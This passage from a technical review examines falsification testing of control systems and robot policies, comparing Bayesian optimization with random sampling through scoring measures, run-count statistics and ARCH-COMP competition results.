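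The software can also fail to adjust the length scales at all. It normally starts from a default value and follows the gradient of the likelihood, which measures how well the model explains the data. Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025), in *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, tried this on a 1,000-dimensional function with a default of about 0.69. The gradient was so close to zero that the length scale never changed. *The Theory and Practice of Highly Scalable Gaussian Process Regression* (2026) describes a related effect, in which the gradient shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√d even when the length scale grows with √d.

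Maximizing the acquisition function is difficult for the same reason. Far from past scenarios, the predicted mean and uncertainty are constant, so the acquisition function is flat. An optimizer typically evaluates the function at many random candidates and then searches uphill from the best few, but in flat regions there is no slope to follow.

Papenmeier and colleagues ran Bayesian optimization on 100-dimensional functions with different length scales, using 10 random points followed by 20 chosen by the method. At length scales of 0.05 and 0.28, the optimizer that maximized the acquisition function returned one of its initial random candidates, so the procedure amounted to random search despite fitting a Gaussian process. At a length scale of 0.5, the optimizer moved away from its initial candidates.

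Some packages add candidates that differ from the best points so far in about 20 coordinates. On a flat surface, these usually have the highest acquisition values because they are the only candidates close to data, so BO becomes a local search around its best results. The same surrogate can therefore act like random search or local search, depending on a software setting that many papers barely mention.

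### Flat and jumping margins

A GP also needs margins that change with the parameters. Ramezani and colleagues warn that in falsification the margin can be constant over large regions or change abruptly, which leaves plain BO with little to learn from.

Requirements with several clauses can produce flat regions. For the quadcopter that must fly low on a low battery, only the larger of the two margins counts. At 90 percent charge, the battery margin is larger, so altitude doesn't affect the result. A falsifier could vary the wind or the flight path for hundreds of simulations without any sign that the quadcopter was flying too high.

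Extra parameters make this worse if the margin changes only when several of them take particular values. Suppose a failure requires each of five parameters to be in a particular fifth of its range, and the margin is the same everywhere outside that region. A surrogate then has no information about where to look and can't be expected to do better than an evenly spread sample.

Jumps in the margin cause a different problem. If a small shift of the bowl makes the policy reach for the plate instead, the margin may drop from 2 cm to −10 cm. A GP with a smooth kernel needs a short length scale to fit both values, and in many dimensions a short length scale makes the GP again treat almost all scenarios as independent.

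### Four remedies and what they assume

*Random linear embeddings* search a low-dimensional slice of the space. REMBO, the best-known version, draws a random matrix A with d rows and m columns, uses BO to choose a vector z of m numbers, and simulates the scenario x = Az. With m = 4, the GP models four dimensions instead of 25. This works if the margin depends on only a few directions in the space and m is large enough to cover them.

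Some values of z give scenarios outside the allowed ranges, and REMBO moves these to the boundary, so it tests the boundary too often. HeSBO, a successor, builds the embedding by hashing, which ties groups of parameters together. ALEBO, another successor, changes the kernel and the way it draws the matrix, partly because a REMBO slice may well miss the optimum. Ramezani and colleagues object that all three methods depend on m, which testers can't easily choose in advance. In an earlier falsification study, REMBO performed about as well as CMA-ES, but the study used a different embedding for each problem and gave no rule for choosing one.

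*Sparse priors* keep all d parameters but initially assume that most of them don't matter. SAASBO gives each parameter a prior that favours a very long length scale, which only evidence in the data can shorten. It is slow because it averages over many plausible sets of length scales instead of picking one. SAASBO suits a scene with 25 parameters of which three affect the policy, but not one in which 20 parameters each have a small effect.

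*Trust regions* limit the model and the search to a box around the best scenario. TuRBO enlarges the box after several improvements in a row and shrinks it after several attempts in a row without one. If the box's sides are a fifth of each range, the typical correlation at d = 25 rises from 0.0002 to 0.72, the same as for one parameter over its full range. But such a box fills only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ of the space, so TuRBO must find a path of falling margins from its starting point to a failure, or restart often enough to find one.

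*Length-scale priors that grow with d* keep the search space unchanged. Hvarfner and colleagues multiply the typical length scale by √d because distances between scenarios grow at that rate. The most probable value under their prior is about 0.2√d, or 0.5 for six parameters and 1.0 for 25. At that value, two typical scenarios have a correlation of 0.14 regardless of dimension. The prior assumes that each parameter has a fairly small effect, but fitting can still shorten individual length scales if the data support it.

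### The return of the plain Gaussian process

Hvarfner and colleagues tested this prior with an otherwise ordinary GP and a version of expected improvement. They called the combination Vanilla BO and compared it with methods including SAASBO, TuRBO and CMA-ES. They ran most methods 20 times on each of the five hardest problems, which had between 124 and 6,392 parameters. Vanilla BO was clearly best on three of the five. SAASBO did best on the 124-parameter car-design problem, and a subspace method did best on an 888-parameter walking task, where its first samples happened to fall in a good region near the centre of the space.

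Other test functions depended on only four or six of their many variables, the case SAASBO was designed for. SAASBO did best on these on average, and Vanilla BO came second while using a small fraction of SAASBO's computing time.

*Standard Gaussian Process is All You Need for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2024) reports a similar conclusion from a comparison with nine specialized methods on eleven benchmarks. A plain GP with a Matérn kernel was best or nearly best on every benchmark. With a Gaussian kernel, it often did poorly until the researchers changed the initial length scales. The kernels' shapes help explain the difference. At d = 25 and a length scale of 0.5, the correlation between typical scenarios is only 0.004 with the Matérn 5/2 kernel, but that is 17 times the correlation with the Gaussian kernel.

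Later studies disagree about why these simple methods work. Papenmeier and colleagues credit the initial length scale rather than the prior. They matched the state of the art without the prior by starting the fit at a length scale of √d/10, where d is the number of parameters, and adding candidates near the best points. They also argue that, with around 1,000 parameters, success comes from local search rather than an accurate model.

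Doumont, Fan and colleagues give some support to that view. They replaced the GP's flexible kernel with a linear one, after mapping the scenarios onto a sphere to keep BO from choosing points on the boundary. On six problems with 60 to 6,392 parameters and 1,000 evaluations each, this nearly linear model matched the best methods. It was usually worse than a standard GP at predicting random points, but about as good at predicting the points that BO chose next. A plausible reason is that those points are close together, and most functions are nearly linear over short distances.

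Tang and colleagues simplified the GP differently, by using a single length scale for all parameters. This often beat a matched version of Vanilla BO, even on functions whose parameters differed in importance. Separate length scales did better when those differences were very large. A robot test that mixes decisive parameters with irrelevant ones may well be such a case.

*BO-Arena* (Doumont, Christie and colleagues, 2026), the newest controlled comparison, ran most methods for 1,000 iterations with 20 random seeds on the same six problems. Adding trust regions to Vanilla BO did not improve its results on any of them. Removing the extra candidates near the best points made no difference to Vanilla BO either, although TuRBO depends on them. This is probably because long length scales already keep the acquisition function from going flat.

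For large budgets, *BO-Arena* fitted the GP only to the latest 100 observations and chose points in batches of 20. This performed about as well as a much more complex method on problems with about 20,000 evaluations. A falsifier running thousands of rollouts could do the same to avoid the cubic growth in computing time.

This evidence does not establish which method is best in general. On three synthetic functions, Doumont and colleagues found that a different method won each time, by a wide margin. Papenmeier and colleagues warn that two of the popular benchmarks have a simple structure that favours long length scales. The *BO-Arena* comparison also found that recent papers had used weak, outdated or wrongly coded baselines. If a falsification study reports that BO did worse than random sampling at d = 30, the reason may be a default length scale rather than the dimension.

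### Hyperparameter tuning and the budget ratio

A common claim about tuning machine-learning models is that random search with twice the budget rivals BO. People often link this claim to *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016), which speeds up random search by stopping unpromising training runs early. The paper reports that this method was more than ten times faster than popular BO methods on a variety of problems. Much of that advantage comes from using less compute per trial, which is harder in falsification because a rollout that looks safe for 50 seconds can still end in a collision.

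The 2020 black-box optimization challenge tested the claim by giving each optimizer the same number of evaluations. According to *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* (Turner, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021), 65 teams submitted optimizers, which ran on 60 hidden tuning problems. Each run had 128 evaluations, in 16 batches of eight. A score of 0 meant doing as well as one average random guess, and 100 meant always finding the best known setting.

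The organizers also calculated how many random evaluations would have given the same score. The table shows the winner and several packages with their default settings.

| Optimizer | Score | Random evaluations for the same score | Ratio to 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning team | 93.5 | 15,512 | 121 |
| TuRBO | 88.9 | 2,756 | 21.5 |
| GPyOpt (GP with expected improvement) | 85.4 | 978 | 7.6 |
| hyperopt (a different surrogate) | 82.4 | 477 | 3.7 |
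| pycma (CMA-ES) | 78.7 | 220 | 1.7 |
| Random search | 75.8 | 128 | 1 |

Of the 65 teams, 61 beat random search, and the top 20 all used a surrogate model. Doubling its budget would have let random search beat CMA-ES but none of the surrogate-based packages in the table, so the claim about twice the budget is wrong by a wide margin for this kind of problem.

Combining optimizers also helped. The second-placed team took half of each batch from TuRBO and half from another GP package. It scored 92.9, while the two packages scored 88.9 and 88.1 on their own. Mixing seems to help on problems where one optimizer gets stuck, and a falsifier could also mix optimizers with almost no overhead.

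However, these were mostly low-dimensional problems. One example from Turner and colleagues has three parameters, each with an expert-chosen range. That is close to ideal for a GP, so the ratios are poor predictors of results in a scene with 25 parameters.

### When one negative margin is enough

Every small improvement counts in tuning, but a falsifier can stop at the first negative margin. The winner's ratio of 121 is for a score that random search needs 15,512 evaluations to reach. Random search finds common failures quickly, which leaves few simulations to save, so ratios this large carry over only to rare failures.

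Stopping early also makes the theory less relevant. Regret bounds concern the distance to the worst scenario in the whole space, which a falsifier doesn't have to find. A local search can ignore nearly all of the cube and still succeed if the margin falls below zero anywhere along its path. This favours trust regions, and Ramezani and colleagues found that TuRBO improved on plain BO for hard falsification problems.

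The same search can get stuck where the margin is low but still positive. In a tuning study, this would be a good result because the value is close to the best, but in falsification it means the search has not found a failure.

The two walking benchmarks also differ from scenario search because their 888 and 6,392 parameters are the weights of a controller that BO is used to improve, not the conditions of a test. Small changes to many weights can add up to a gradual change in the score, which suits long length scales. Changing scenario parameters may leave the margin flat or make it jump, and a GP has failed on driving scenarios with 461 parameters.

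A tester could check whether a surrogate is learning anything by holding back some random simulations and comparing its predicted margins with the observed ones. If the predictions are no better than the average margin, the surrogate is not a useful model of the space as a whole. It may still help near the best scenario, since the linear surrogates of Doumont, Fan and colleagues predicted random points relatively poorly but optimized as well as the best GPs. Comparing Bayesian optimization with random sampling, using the same number of simulations for each, is more informative.

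## How the comparisons are scored

Even with equal budgets, whether random sampling or Bayesian optimization (BO) does better can depend on which measure the tester uses. Five measures are common, and two of them can rank the same runs in opposite orders.

### Five measures

| Measure | Question |
|---|---|
| Falsification rate | How often does a search find any failure within the budget? |
| Simulations to first failure | How much does one failure cost? |
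| Number of failing scenarios | How many failures does a fixed budget yield? |
| Best margin, or simple regret | How bad is the worst scenario found? |
| Area under the progress curve | How fast does the search improve along the way? |

The *falsification rate* is the share of repeated runs that find at least one failure. It barely distinguishes between methods when each run has many simulations. With a failure volume of 0.01 and 300 simulations per run, random sampling finds a failure in 95 percent of runs, so even a falsifier that finds failures ten times as fast can raise the rate by only five percentage points.

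Counting failing scenarios suits a tester who wants many examples, perhaps to retrain the policy. But many of these scenarios may share one cause, and *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) treats counts that ignore this redundancy as biased. One count used for vision-language-action models includes a failing scenario only if the task is still feasible in it.

*Simple regret* is the gap between the worst scenario a search has found and the worst one known. Osikowicz, McMinn and colleagues could calculate it in *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization for Simulation Based Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* because they had already simulated all 100,000 scenarios in their pool. At 6 seconds each, those simulations would take about a week on one simulator. A search can reach zero regret without finding a failure if the policy is safe in every scenario.

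The area under the curve of regret against budget favors methods that reduce regret early. Osikowicz and colleagues compared ordinary BO with a version that saves time by running some simulations at a lower frame rate. The faster version scored 16.8 percent better on this measure, but regret did not differ significantly between the two by the end of the budget. The faster version is therefore mainly useful to testers who can stop early.

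In *COCO*, a guide to benchmarking optimizers, Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) argue for fixing a target and counting the evaluations needed to reach it. Halving the number of simulations is easier to interpret than halving the margin, because nobody knows in advance how much harder the smaller margin is to reach. Falsification has a natural target, a margin below zero, so the number of simulations to first failure is usually the most useful measure. It is difficult to apply to runs that never find a failure.

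### One data set, two rankings

Suppose a tester runs two falsifiers ten times each, with at most 100 simulations per run. These invented results show when each run found its first failure.

| | Random | Guided |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations to first failure | 12, 19, 27, 38, 49, 58, 71, 86 | 8, 14, 22, 36 |
| Runs without a failure | 2 | 6 |
| Falsification rate | 80% | 40% |
| Mean over successful runs | 45 | 20 |
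| Corrected cost per failure | 70 | 170 |

The guided falsifier succeeds half as often as random sampling, but it looks more than twice as fast if the tester averages only over successful runs. This *success-only average* leaves out the 600 simulations in the guided falsifier's six runs that found no failures.

The *corrected cost per failure* includes them. It is the number of simulations spent in all runs, divided by the number of successful runs:

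- random: (360 + 2 × 100) / 8 = 70
- guided: (80 + 6 × 100) / 4 = 170

This measure is known in the optimization literature as the expected running time. It estimates how many simulations a tester would need if they restarted the falsifier until a run succeeded. With a success rate of 40 percent, an average of 1.5 runs fail before one succeeds. The failed runs use 150 simulations, and the successful run adds 20.

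For random sampling, the expected number of simulations in a run is (1 − (1 − p)^B)/p, where p is the probability that a simulation finds a failure and B is the budget. The chance that the run succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^B. Dividing the first by the second gives 1/p expected simulations per failure found, whatever the budget. The average over successful runs alone does depend on the budget. With a budget of 1,500, it is about 570 simulations for p = 0.001 and 730 for p = 0.0001, so it rises by less than a third when failures become ten times as rare.

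The corrected number of simulations per success for a guided falsifier can depend heavily on when the tester stops an unsuccessful run, as Hansen and colleagues warn. All four guided successes above came within 36 simulations. If the tester had stopped every run after 40, the guided falsifier would have needed (80 + 6 × 40)/4 = 80 simulations per success, against 84 for random sampling. The guided falsifier seems to get stuck, and restarting it sooner would remove most of its disadvantage. The tester should choose the restart point before seeing the results, though, or confirm it with new runs.

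Rankings of real results can reverse in the same way. In one test from the yearly falsification competition, five cars drive in a line and must keep their distances. The competition allows ten runs of up to 1,500 simulations each. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, list six successful runs for uniform random sampling, with a mean of 396.7 simulations, and three for a guided tool called ATheNA, with a mean of 46.7. Both means leave out failed runs. If each failed run used all 1,500 simulations, random sampling took about 1,400 simulations per success and ATheNA took about 3,550.

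If no run succeeds, the corrected evaluation count is undefined. *SQG-Differential Evolution for difficult optimization problems under a tight function evaluation budget* (2017) concludes that it must then exceed the total number of evaluations used. That conclusion is too strong, because a random falsifier that needs 500 simulations on average to find a failure will find none in 1,000 simulations 14 percent of the time.

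### Unequal conditions

A *mismatched baseline* searches a different space from the optimizer or is scored by a different definition of failure. In the earlier example of the bowl and lamp, a baseline that sampled ranges twice as wide as the optimizer's would make the optimizer look four times as efficient, even if the optimizer also chose at random.

Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, found a mismatch in how a published comparison detected failures. The comparison had reported that MORLOT, a reinforcement learning method, beat random testing of a driving policy. A setting in its code determined whether the random baseline detected crashes with the simulator's collision sensors or only from the distances between objects. Those distances often stayed just above zero in a collision, so many of the baseline's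 crashes weren't counted.

Giamattei and colleagues ran each method 20 times on three routes, for four hours per run. The table gives the mean number of violations per run.

| Route | MORLOT | Random, with sensors | Random, distances only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

With the sensors on, random testing was statistically indistinguishable from MORLOT, so MORLOT's whole advantage had come from the detector. Giamattei and colleagues then redesigned the learning method, and the new version beat random testing. Their earlier result is therefore evidence against one comparison, not against guided search.

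A comparison can also favor BO unfairly by leaving out its initial samples. Suppose a BO run simulates 20 random scenarios, then 15 chosen using the surrogate, and the policy first fails in the last one. Finding that failure took 35 simulations. If a study reports only the 15, BO appears twice as efficient as a random falsifier that needs 30, when it is slightly less efficient.

The evaluation count must include the initial random samples, but it doesn't show whether the surrogate helped, because a run can find a failure before the surrogate is used. The BO tool in the competition starts with 100 random scenarios, which would contain a failure 87 percent of the time if each scenario fails with probability p = 0.02. Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *A Practical Guide for Using Statistical Tests to Assess Randomized Algorithms*, describe a similar problem in a prize-winning study of automatic bug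 repair that used an evolutionary search with a population of 40. For half of the programs, the search needed 41 evaluations or fewer on average, so it typically found the repair in the random first population, before any evolution. A study can rule this out by reporting how many runs ended during the initial batch.

Developers do part of the search through *hand-tuning*, which nobody counts. ATheNA's developers wrote a separate score for each competition requirement by reverse-engineering the model under test. For one requirement about gear changes, the score did not use the safety margin and rewarded throttle settings that began near 35, 0 and 50 percent. The developers of FlexiFal, which uses a decision tree as its surrogate, chose the size of its initial data set by trial and error, looking for the smallest set that still led to a failure.

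If developers try five settings with ten runs of 100 simulations each, they may use 5,000 simulations before the scored runs begin. A falsifier that then saves 50 simulations per search needs 100 searches to make up for them. Reporting the best setting's results from those same runs also exaggerates its success. If all five settings truly succeed 60 percent of the time, there is a 60 percent chance that at least one will succeed in eight or more of its ten runs.

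Simulation counts leave out overhead and lost parallelism. Khandait and colleagues report that for Part-X, a falsifier that fits Gaussian processes to parts of the scenario space, simulation took 39 to 96 percent of the computing time, depending on the requirement. At 39 percent, each simulation effectively takes about two and a half times as much computing time as it would without the overhead.

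Suppose random sampling needs 100 simulations on average and a guided falsifier needs 40. With eight simulators in parallel, random sampling takes about 13 rounds, while the guided falsifier takes 40 if it chooses one scenario at a time. If simulation is only 39 percent of the falsifier's computing time, those 40 rounds take as long as 102 rounds of simulation alone. Hansen and colleagues still prefer to count evaluations, because the count doesn't depend on the programming language or the machine, and a tester can convert it to time afterwards. Testers can do this only if studies publish their overhead and batch size.

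### How many runs are enough

Six successes in ten runs give a falsification rate of 60 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 26 to 88 percent. A falsifier with a true rate of 26 percent would get six or more successes 2.5 percent of the time, and one with a true rate of 88 percent would get six or fewer just as rarely. With 60 successes in 100 runs, the interval narrows to 50 to 70 percent.

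Fisher's exact test compares two success counts. Its *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both methods are equally good, and researchers usually call a result significant if this is below 0.05. With ten runs each, 10 successes against 6 gives a p-value of 0.09, and 10 against 5 gives 0.03. The competition result above, 6 against 3, gives 0.37, so the corrected ranking could easily be due to chance as well. A tester needs 80 to 90 runs of each method to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 60 and 80 percent.

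Arcuri and Briand recommend running each method at least 1,000 times on each problem, or explaining why that was impossible. They audited 16 software engineering papers from 2009 that used randomized algorithms. About half relied on a single run for at least some of their results, and six used 30 or more runs. Five reported a statistical test, and none reported a standardized effect size.

Later audits looked at fuzzing, which searches for software bugs by feeding programs large numbers of generated inputs. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) examined 32 papers and found problems in every evaluation. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) shows how a ranking can change with more runs. After 10 runs, the fuzzers AFL and Fairfuzz were clearly ahead of AFLFast, but after 30 all three performed equally well. When computing time is limited, the paper recommends more runs rather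 than longer ones.

Driving studies now often report significance tests and effect sizes but still use few runs. *EpiTESTER* (2023) describes ten repeats as common in the field, and *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also used ten. Running time is part of the reason. At 6 seconds per rollout, 1,000 runs of 3,200 rollouts each would take 222 days if done one after another.

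The random baseline takes much less computing time to measure than the guided search, because its draws are independent and a tester can pool them. If 50 of 5,000 random simulations fail, the failure probability p is about 0.01, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.007 to 0.013. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n then gives the falsification rate for any budget of n simulations. The computing time saved can be used to repeat the guided search.

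### The Mann-Whitney test and A12

The *A12* effect size accounts for how quickly each run succeeded, which success counts don't measure. It compares every run of one method with every run of the other to give the probability that a random run of the first does better than a random run of the second. Ties count as half, so 0.5 means no difference.

The invented data set gives 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of runs. The guided run that took 8 simulations beats all ten random runs, and those that took 14, 22 and 36 beat nine, eight and seven. Each of the six unsuccessful guided runs loses to the eight successful random runs and ties with the two unsuccessful ones, earning half a point per tie, or one point in total. The guided falsifier therefore scores 10 + 9 + 8 + 7 + 6 = 40 points, and its A12 is 40/100 = 0.40.

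The *Mann-Whitney U test* checks whether that total could be due to chance. If the two methods were equally good, the total would average 50 with a standard deviation of about 13, so 40 is well within the range expected by chance, and the p-value is about 0.46. Ten runs are too few to tell these falsifiers apart by this measure.

Leaving out the unsuccessful runs reverses the result here too, with the guided falsifier winning 26 of 32 pairs, for an A12 of 0.81. Arcuri and Briand suggest comparing success rates first, and comparing the times of successful runs only if the rates show no statistically or practically significant difference. The difference between 80 and 40 percent is large in practice, but with ten runs each its p-value is 0.17. A researcher who checked only statistical significance would therefore go on to compare times and favour the guided falsifier.

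A12 and the mean number of simulations can also give different rankings when every run succeeds. Suppose a guided falsifier always needs exactly 85 simulations, while random sampling needs 100 on average. Random sampling still finishes first 57 percent of the time, because a few very long searches raise its mean. Arcuri and Briand prefer the Mann-Whitney test to the t-test, which compares means, partly because such skewed results violate the t-test's assumptions. But the mean is the better measure for a tester who wants to limit the total number of simulations, and the guided falsifier needs 15 percent fewer on average.

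## Results from the yearly falsification competition

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for tools that test and verify models of physical systems such as cars and aircraft. Its falsification category is the largest open comparison of falsifiers that includes uniform random sampling. For the 2026 edition, Khandait and colleagues list results on 40 tests for both random sampling and ConBO-LS, a Bayesian optimization tool. Random sampling did better on 19 tests and ConBO-LS on 18, with three ties. Most of ConBO-LS's clear wins came on tests where failures were rare.

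Here, one method is "better" than another if it succeeded in more of its ten runs or, when both succeeded equally often, used fewer simulations on average. Each run could use up to 1,500 simulations.

### The models

The competition tests control systems rather than robot policies. There are no cameras or objects to rearrange, and most of the controllers are conventional software. A scenario is usually a signal over time, such as how hard a driver presses the throttle and brake during a 30-second drive. A falsifier describes the signal by its values at a few moments, and those values are the scenario parameters.

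| Model | What varies | Parameters | One of its requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic transmission (AT) | Throttle and brake | Up to 14 | Speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds |
| Engine fuel control (AFC) | Throttle and engine speed | 11 | Fuel mixture settles soon after a throttle jump |
| Neural magnet controller (NN) | Target position of a floating magnet | 3 | Magnet settles near the target |
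| Chasing cars (CC) | Throttle and brake of the first of five cars | 40 | Cars keep their distances |
| F-16 | Roll, pitch and yaw at the start | 3 | Aircraft doesn't hit the ground |
| Pacemaker (PM) | Lower limit on the heart rate | 5 | Number of paced beats stays within limits |

The parameter counts are for the second of two input formats, in which every tool must use signals that stay constant for a set time and then jump. In the first format, each tool chooses how to describe the signals, so two tools may be searching different spaces.

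The number of simulations random sampling needs on average to find a failure depends only on the failure volume p, not on the number of parameters, so the same calculation applies to robots. For example, in the competition's second format, random sampling needed an average of 12 to 37 simulations for four of the chasing-cars requirements, which have 40 parameters, and 277 for the magnet controller, which has three.

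Surrogate performance in the competition is less likely to carry over to robot manipulation policies. The competition's safety margins come from speeds, distances and engine revolutions, which often change gradually with the inputs, and many of the failures lie at extreme inputs. If a manipulation policy fails because it confuses a bowl with a plate, its safety margin may not change gradually, and the failure may not lie at an extreme input.

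### Random sampling against ConBO-LS

The table shows nine of the 40 tests. The numbers in brackets are the mean simulation counts that Khandait and colleagues report. The last two columns give the corrected number of simulations per failure found, which includes simulations from runs that found no failure.

| Test and format | Random: successes (mean) | ConBO-LS: successes (mean) | Random: corrected cost | ConBO-LS: corrected cost |
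|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT2, first | 10/10 (7.6) | 10/10 (9.7) | 7.6 | 9.7 |
| AT6b, first | 10/10 (251) | 9/10 (545) | 251 | 605 |
| NN, first | 10/10 (39) | 10/10 (367) | 39 | 367 |
| AT54, first | 3/10 (932) | 6/10 (1,008) | 4,432 | 1,681 |
| CCx, first | 7/10 (338) | 10/10 (232) | 981 | 232 |
| PM, first | 8/10 (572) | 10/10 (201) | 947 | 201 |
| NN, second | 10/10 (277) | 10/10 (76) | 277 | 76 |
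| AT1, second | 0/10 | 5/10 (1,132) | No failure in 15,000 | 2,263 |
| AFC27, second | 0/10 | 10/10 (102) | No failure in 15,000 | 102 |

AT54 shows why the correction matters. The requirement is that once the car shifts into fourth gear, it stays there for at least 2.5 seconds. Random sampling violated it in three of ten runs, after 932 simulations on average. The other seven runs used all 1,500 simulations without a failure, so the cost of each failure was

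(3 × 932 + 7 × 1,500) / 3 = 13,296 / 3 = 4,432 simulations

The reported mean number of simulations needed to find a failure is slightly lower for random sampling (932) than for ConBO-LS (1,008). After correction, random sampling needed more than twice as many simulations per failure as ConBO-LS. These figures are imprecise, because random sampling found only three failures in 13,296 simulations, which is compatible with a true average of anywhere from about 1,500 to 21,000 simulations per failure. The difference between six successes for ConBO-LS and three for random sampling could easily be chance.

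The correction for ConBO-LS is different because its means seem to include failed runs, against the competition's rule. On one chasing-cars requirement, CC4, ConBO-LS has a single successful run but a mean of 1,387.3 and a median of 1,500, which would be equal if they covered only that run. The figures fit one success after 373 simulations and nine failed runs counted as 1,500 each. Khandait (2024), in *ARCH-COMP 2024*, also reports a median of 324.5 for the nine successes on AT6b, although the median of nine whole numbers must be a whole number. The table therefore treats ConBO-LS's means as averages over all ten runs. If they did leave out failures, its corrected figure on AT54 would be about 2,008 simulations, still less than half of random sampling's.

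### When the surrogate made a difference

On 20 of the 40 tests, ConBO-LS's median was below 100 simulations, so at least half of its runs ended within the initial batch of 100 samples, before it had used the surrogate to choose any scenarios. On AT2, one of these tests, the results of 7.6 and 9.7 simulations both come from random sampling, so the difference between them is not evidence about BO.

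Almost all the tests on which random sampling did better than ConBO-LS were ones where it found a failure in every run, as the arithmetic of waiting times predicts. There were 27 such tests, and random sampling did better on 18 of them. On the other 13, at least one random run found no failure. ConBO-LS did better on nine of those, random sampling did better on one, and three were ties.

Few of these differences are statistically convincing individually. By Fisher's exact test, 10 successes against 0 on AFC27 gives a p-value of about 0.00001, and 5 against 0 on AT1 gives 0.03. The chasing-cars test CCx gives 0.21 in the first format. Pooling the two formats gives 0.008 on CCx, where ConBO-LS succeeded in 20 of 20 runs and random sampling in 13 of 20. This pooled result is fairly good for BO in a search space that has 40 parameters in one of the two formats.

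The most decisive win, on AFC27, may be due more to the location of the failures than to the quality of the surrogate model. ConBO-LS needed 101.8 simulations on average, so the first or second scenario it chose with its surrogate usually violated the requirement. The requirement is triggered only when the throttle jumps from below 8.8 degrees to above 40 degrees, or the reverse, within a twentieth of a second, which extreme inputs easily produce.

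An earlier edition supports this reading. In *ARCH-COMP18 Category Report*, Dokhanchi, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2018) compared several methods on the same requirement, with 50 runs of 100 simulations each. Random sampling succeeded in 7 runs and simulated annealing, which is guided by the margin, in 9. A third method also sampled at random but tried the extreme throttle positions first. It succeeded in all 50 runs, after six simulations on average. They concluded that black-box search did little better than random sampling on this problem, and that a strong bias towards extremes can work very well.

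AT1 is similar. The car most easily exceeds a speed of 120 within 20 seconds if the driver holds the throttle down and never brakes, which is a corner of the search space. Uniform sampling almost never lands near a particular corner of a 14-parameter space, but Bayesian optimization can move toward that corner once its surrogate model fits the trend that more throttle and less brake lower the margin.

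A tester can try extreme settings on a robot policy without fitting a surrogate model. If the policy fails when the lamp is at its dimmest and the camera is tilted as far as possible, testing a short list of extreme combinations may reveal the failure sooner than Bayesian optimization would. The list won't help if the failure occurs only at intermediate values.

### Why ConBO-LS lost on AT6

Random sampling did better on all eight tests of the AT6 requirements, four in each format. A scenario violates one of these requirements if the car reaches a certain speed while the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds.

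Suppose the engine peaks at 3,800 revolutions and the car reaches a speed of 40, above the limit of 35. The requirement still holds because the engine went above 3,000. Its two clauses have margins of 800 and −5, and the overall margin is the larger, 800. A falsifier that stores only this number records how far the engine was above its threshold but nothing about the car's speed. Once the engine is slow enough, the speed clause determines the overall margin, which falls from hundreds to single digits.

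This is the same difficulty as in the quadcopter example, made worse by the different units. ForeSee, another tool in the competition, avoids it by choosing one clause at a time with a tree search and then using CMA-ES to violate that clause, so it never has to compare revolutions with speed. In the second format, ForeSee needed 252 simulations on average for AT6b, random sampling needed 472, and ConBO-LS needed about 1,300 after correction. ForeSee also needed fewer simulations than random sampling on AT6a and AT6c, but slightly more when all three requirements were combined.

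Robot requirements also often mix units. One clause may use centimetres for the distance between a gripper and a bowl, and another may use newtons for force. Rescaling the clauses to similar ranges before combining them is an easy precaution.

### What else differed between the two methods

ConBO-LS was at a disadvantage because it had 1,500 simulations for all of a model's requirements together, while random sampling had 1,500 for each requirement. The transmission model has ten requirements, so random sampling could run up to ten times as many simulations on it. ConBO-LS searches for violations of all the requirements jointly and drops each requirement once it finds a violation.

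An older version of the tool, called ConBO, started from 20 samples and searched for each requirement separately. *ARCH-COMP 2023 Category Report* (Menghi, Arcaini and colleagues, 2023) lists it with ten successes out of ten on AT1 in both formats, after about 106 simulations. The newer version had none in the first format and five in the second. On the magnet controller in the first format, the older version took 36 simulations, about the same as random sampling's 39, while the newer one took 367. The large deficit in the table is therefore probably due to how the newer version was set up.

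The first 100 samples of the newer version, ConBO-LS, make that deficit even harder to attribute to BO. If random sampling finds a failure every 39 simulations on average, 100 random samples should all miss only about 7 percent of the time. ConBO-LS's median was 236, so at least five of its ten runs found no failure in their first 100 samples. The two methods probably searched different kinds of signal, which the first format allows.

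On AT6b in the first format, the older version succeeded in six of ten runs and random sampling in all ten, so the shared budget doesn't explain the losses on AT6.

The input format can matter far more than the choice of falsifier. AT51 is the same requirement as AT54, but for first gear. The two formats test it on the same car and differ only in the shape of the throttle and brake signals. In the first format, random sampling found a violation in one of ten runs, with a corrected count of about 14,400 simulations. In the second, it found one in every run and needed 20.5 simulations on average.

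This can make comparisons misleading. On AT51, random sampling was faster than ForeSee when both used signals that jump between constant values. ForeSee used such signals in both formats and needed 34 simulations in each. In the first format, random sampling used a different kind of signal, and ForeSee appears to beat it by a factor of more than 400.

The results also come from different years. The random-sampling figures have not changed since at least the 2023 edition, and those for ConBO-LS first appeared in 2024. Khandait and colleagues say the models haven't changed in a way that invalidates these figures, but nobody has since repeated the random baseline with more than ten runs.

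### Part-X and the size of the failure region

Part-X, from the same toolbox as ConBO-LS, estimates the failure volume p as well as searching for failures. It divides the scenario space into boxes, fits a Gaussian process (GP) in each, and splits the boxes that it can't yet classify as safe or failing. It then estimates p with a 95 percent interval. If the estimate is right, random sampling should need about 1/p simulations to find a failure, so the random sampling results can be used to check it.

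| Test and format | Part-X's interval for p | Predicted mean wait | Random sampling's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT2, first | 0.095 to 0.180 | 6 to 11 | 7.6 |
| AT53, first | 0.025 to 0.426 | 2 to 41 | 18.6 |
| AT6b, first | 0.095 to 0.288 | 3 to 11 | 251 |
| AT51, second | 0.222 to 0.586 | 2 to 5 | 20.5 |
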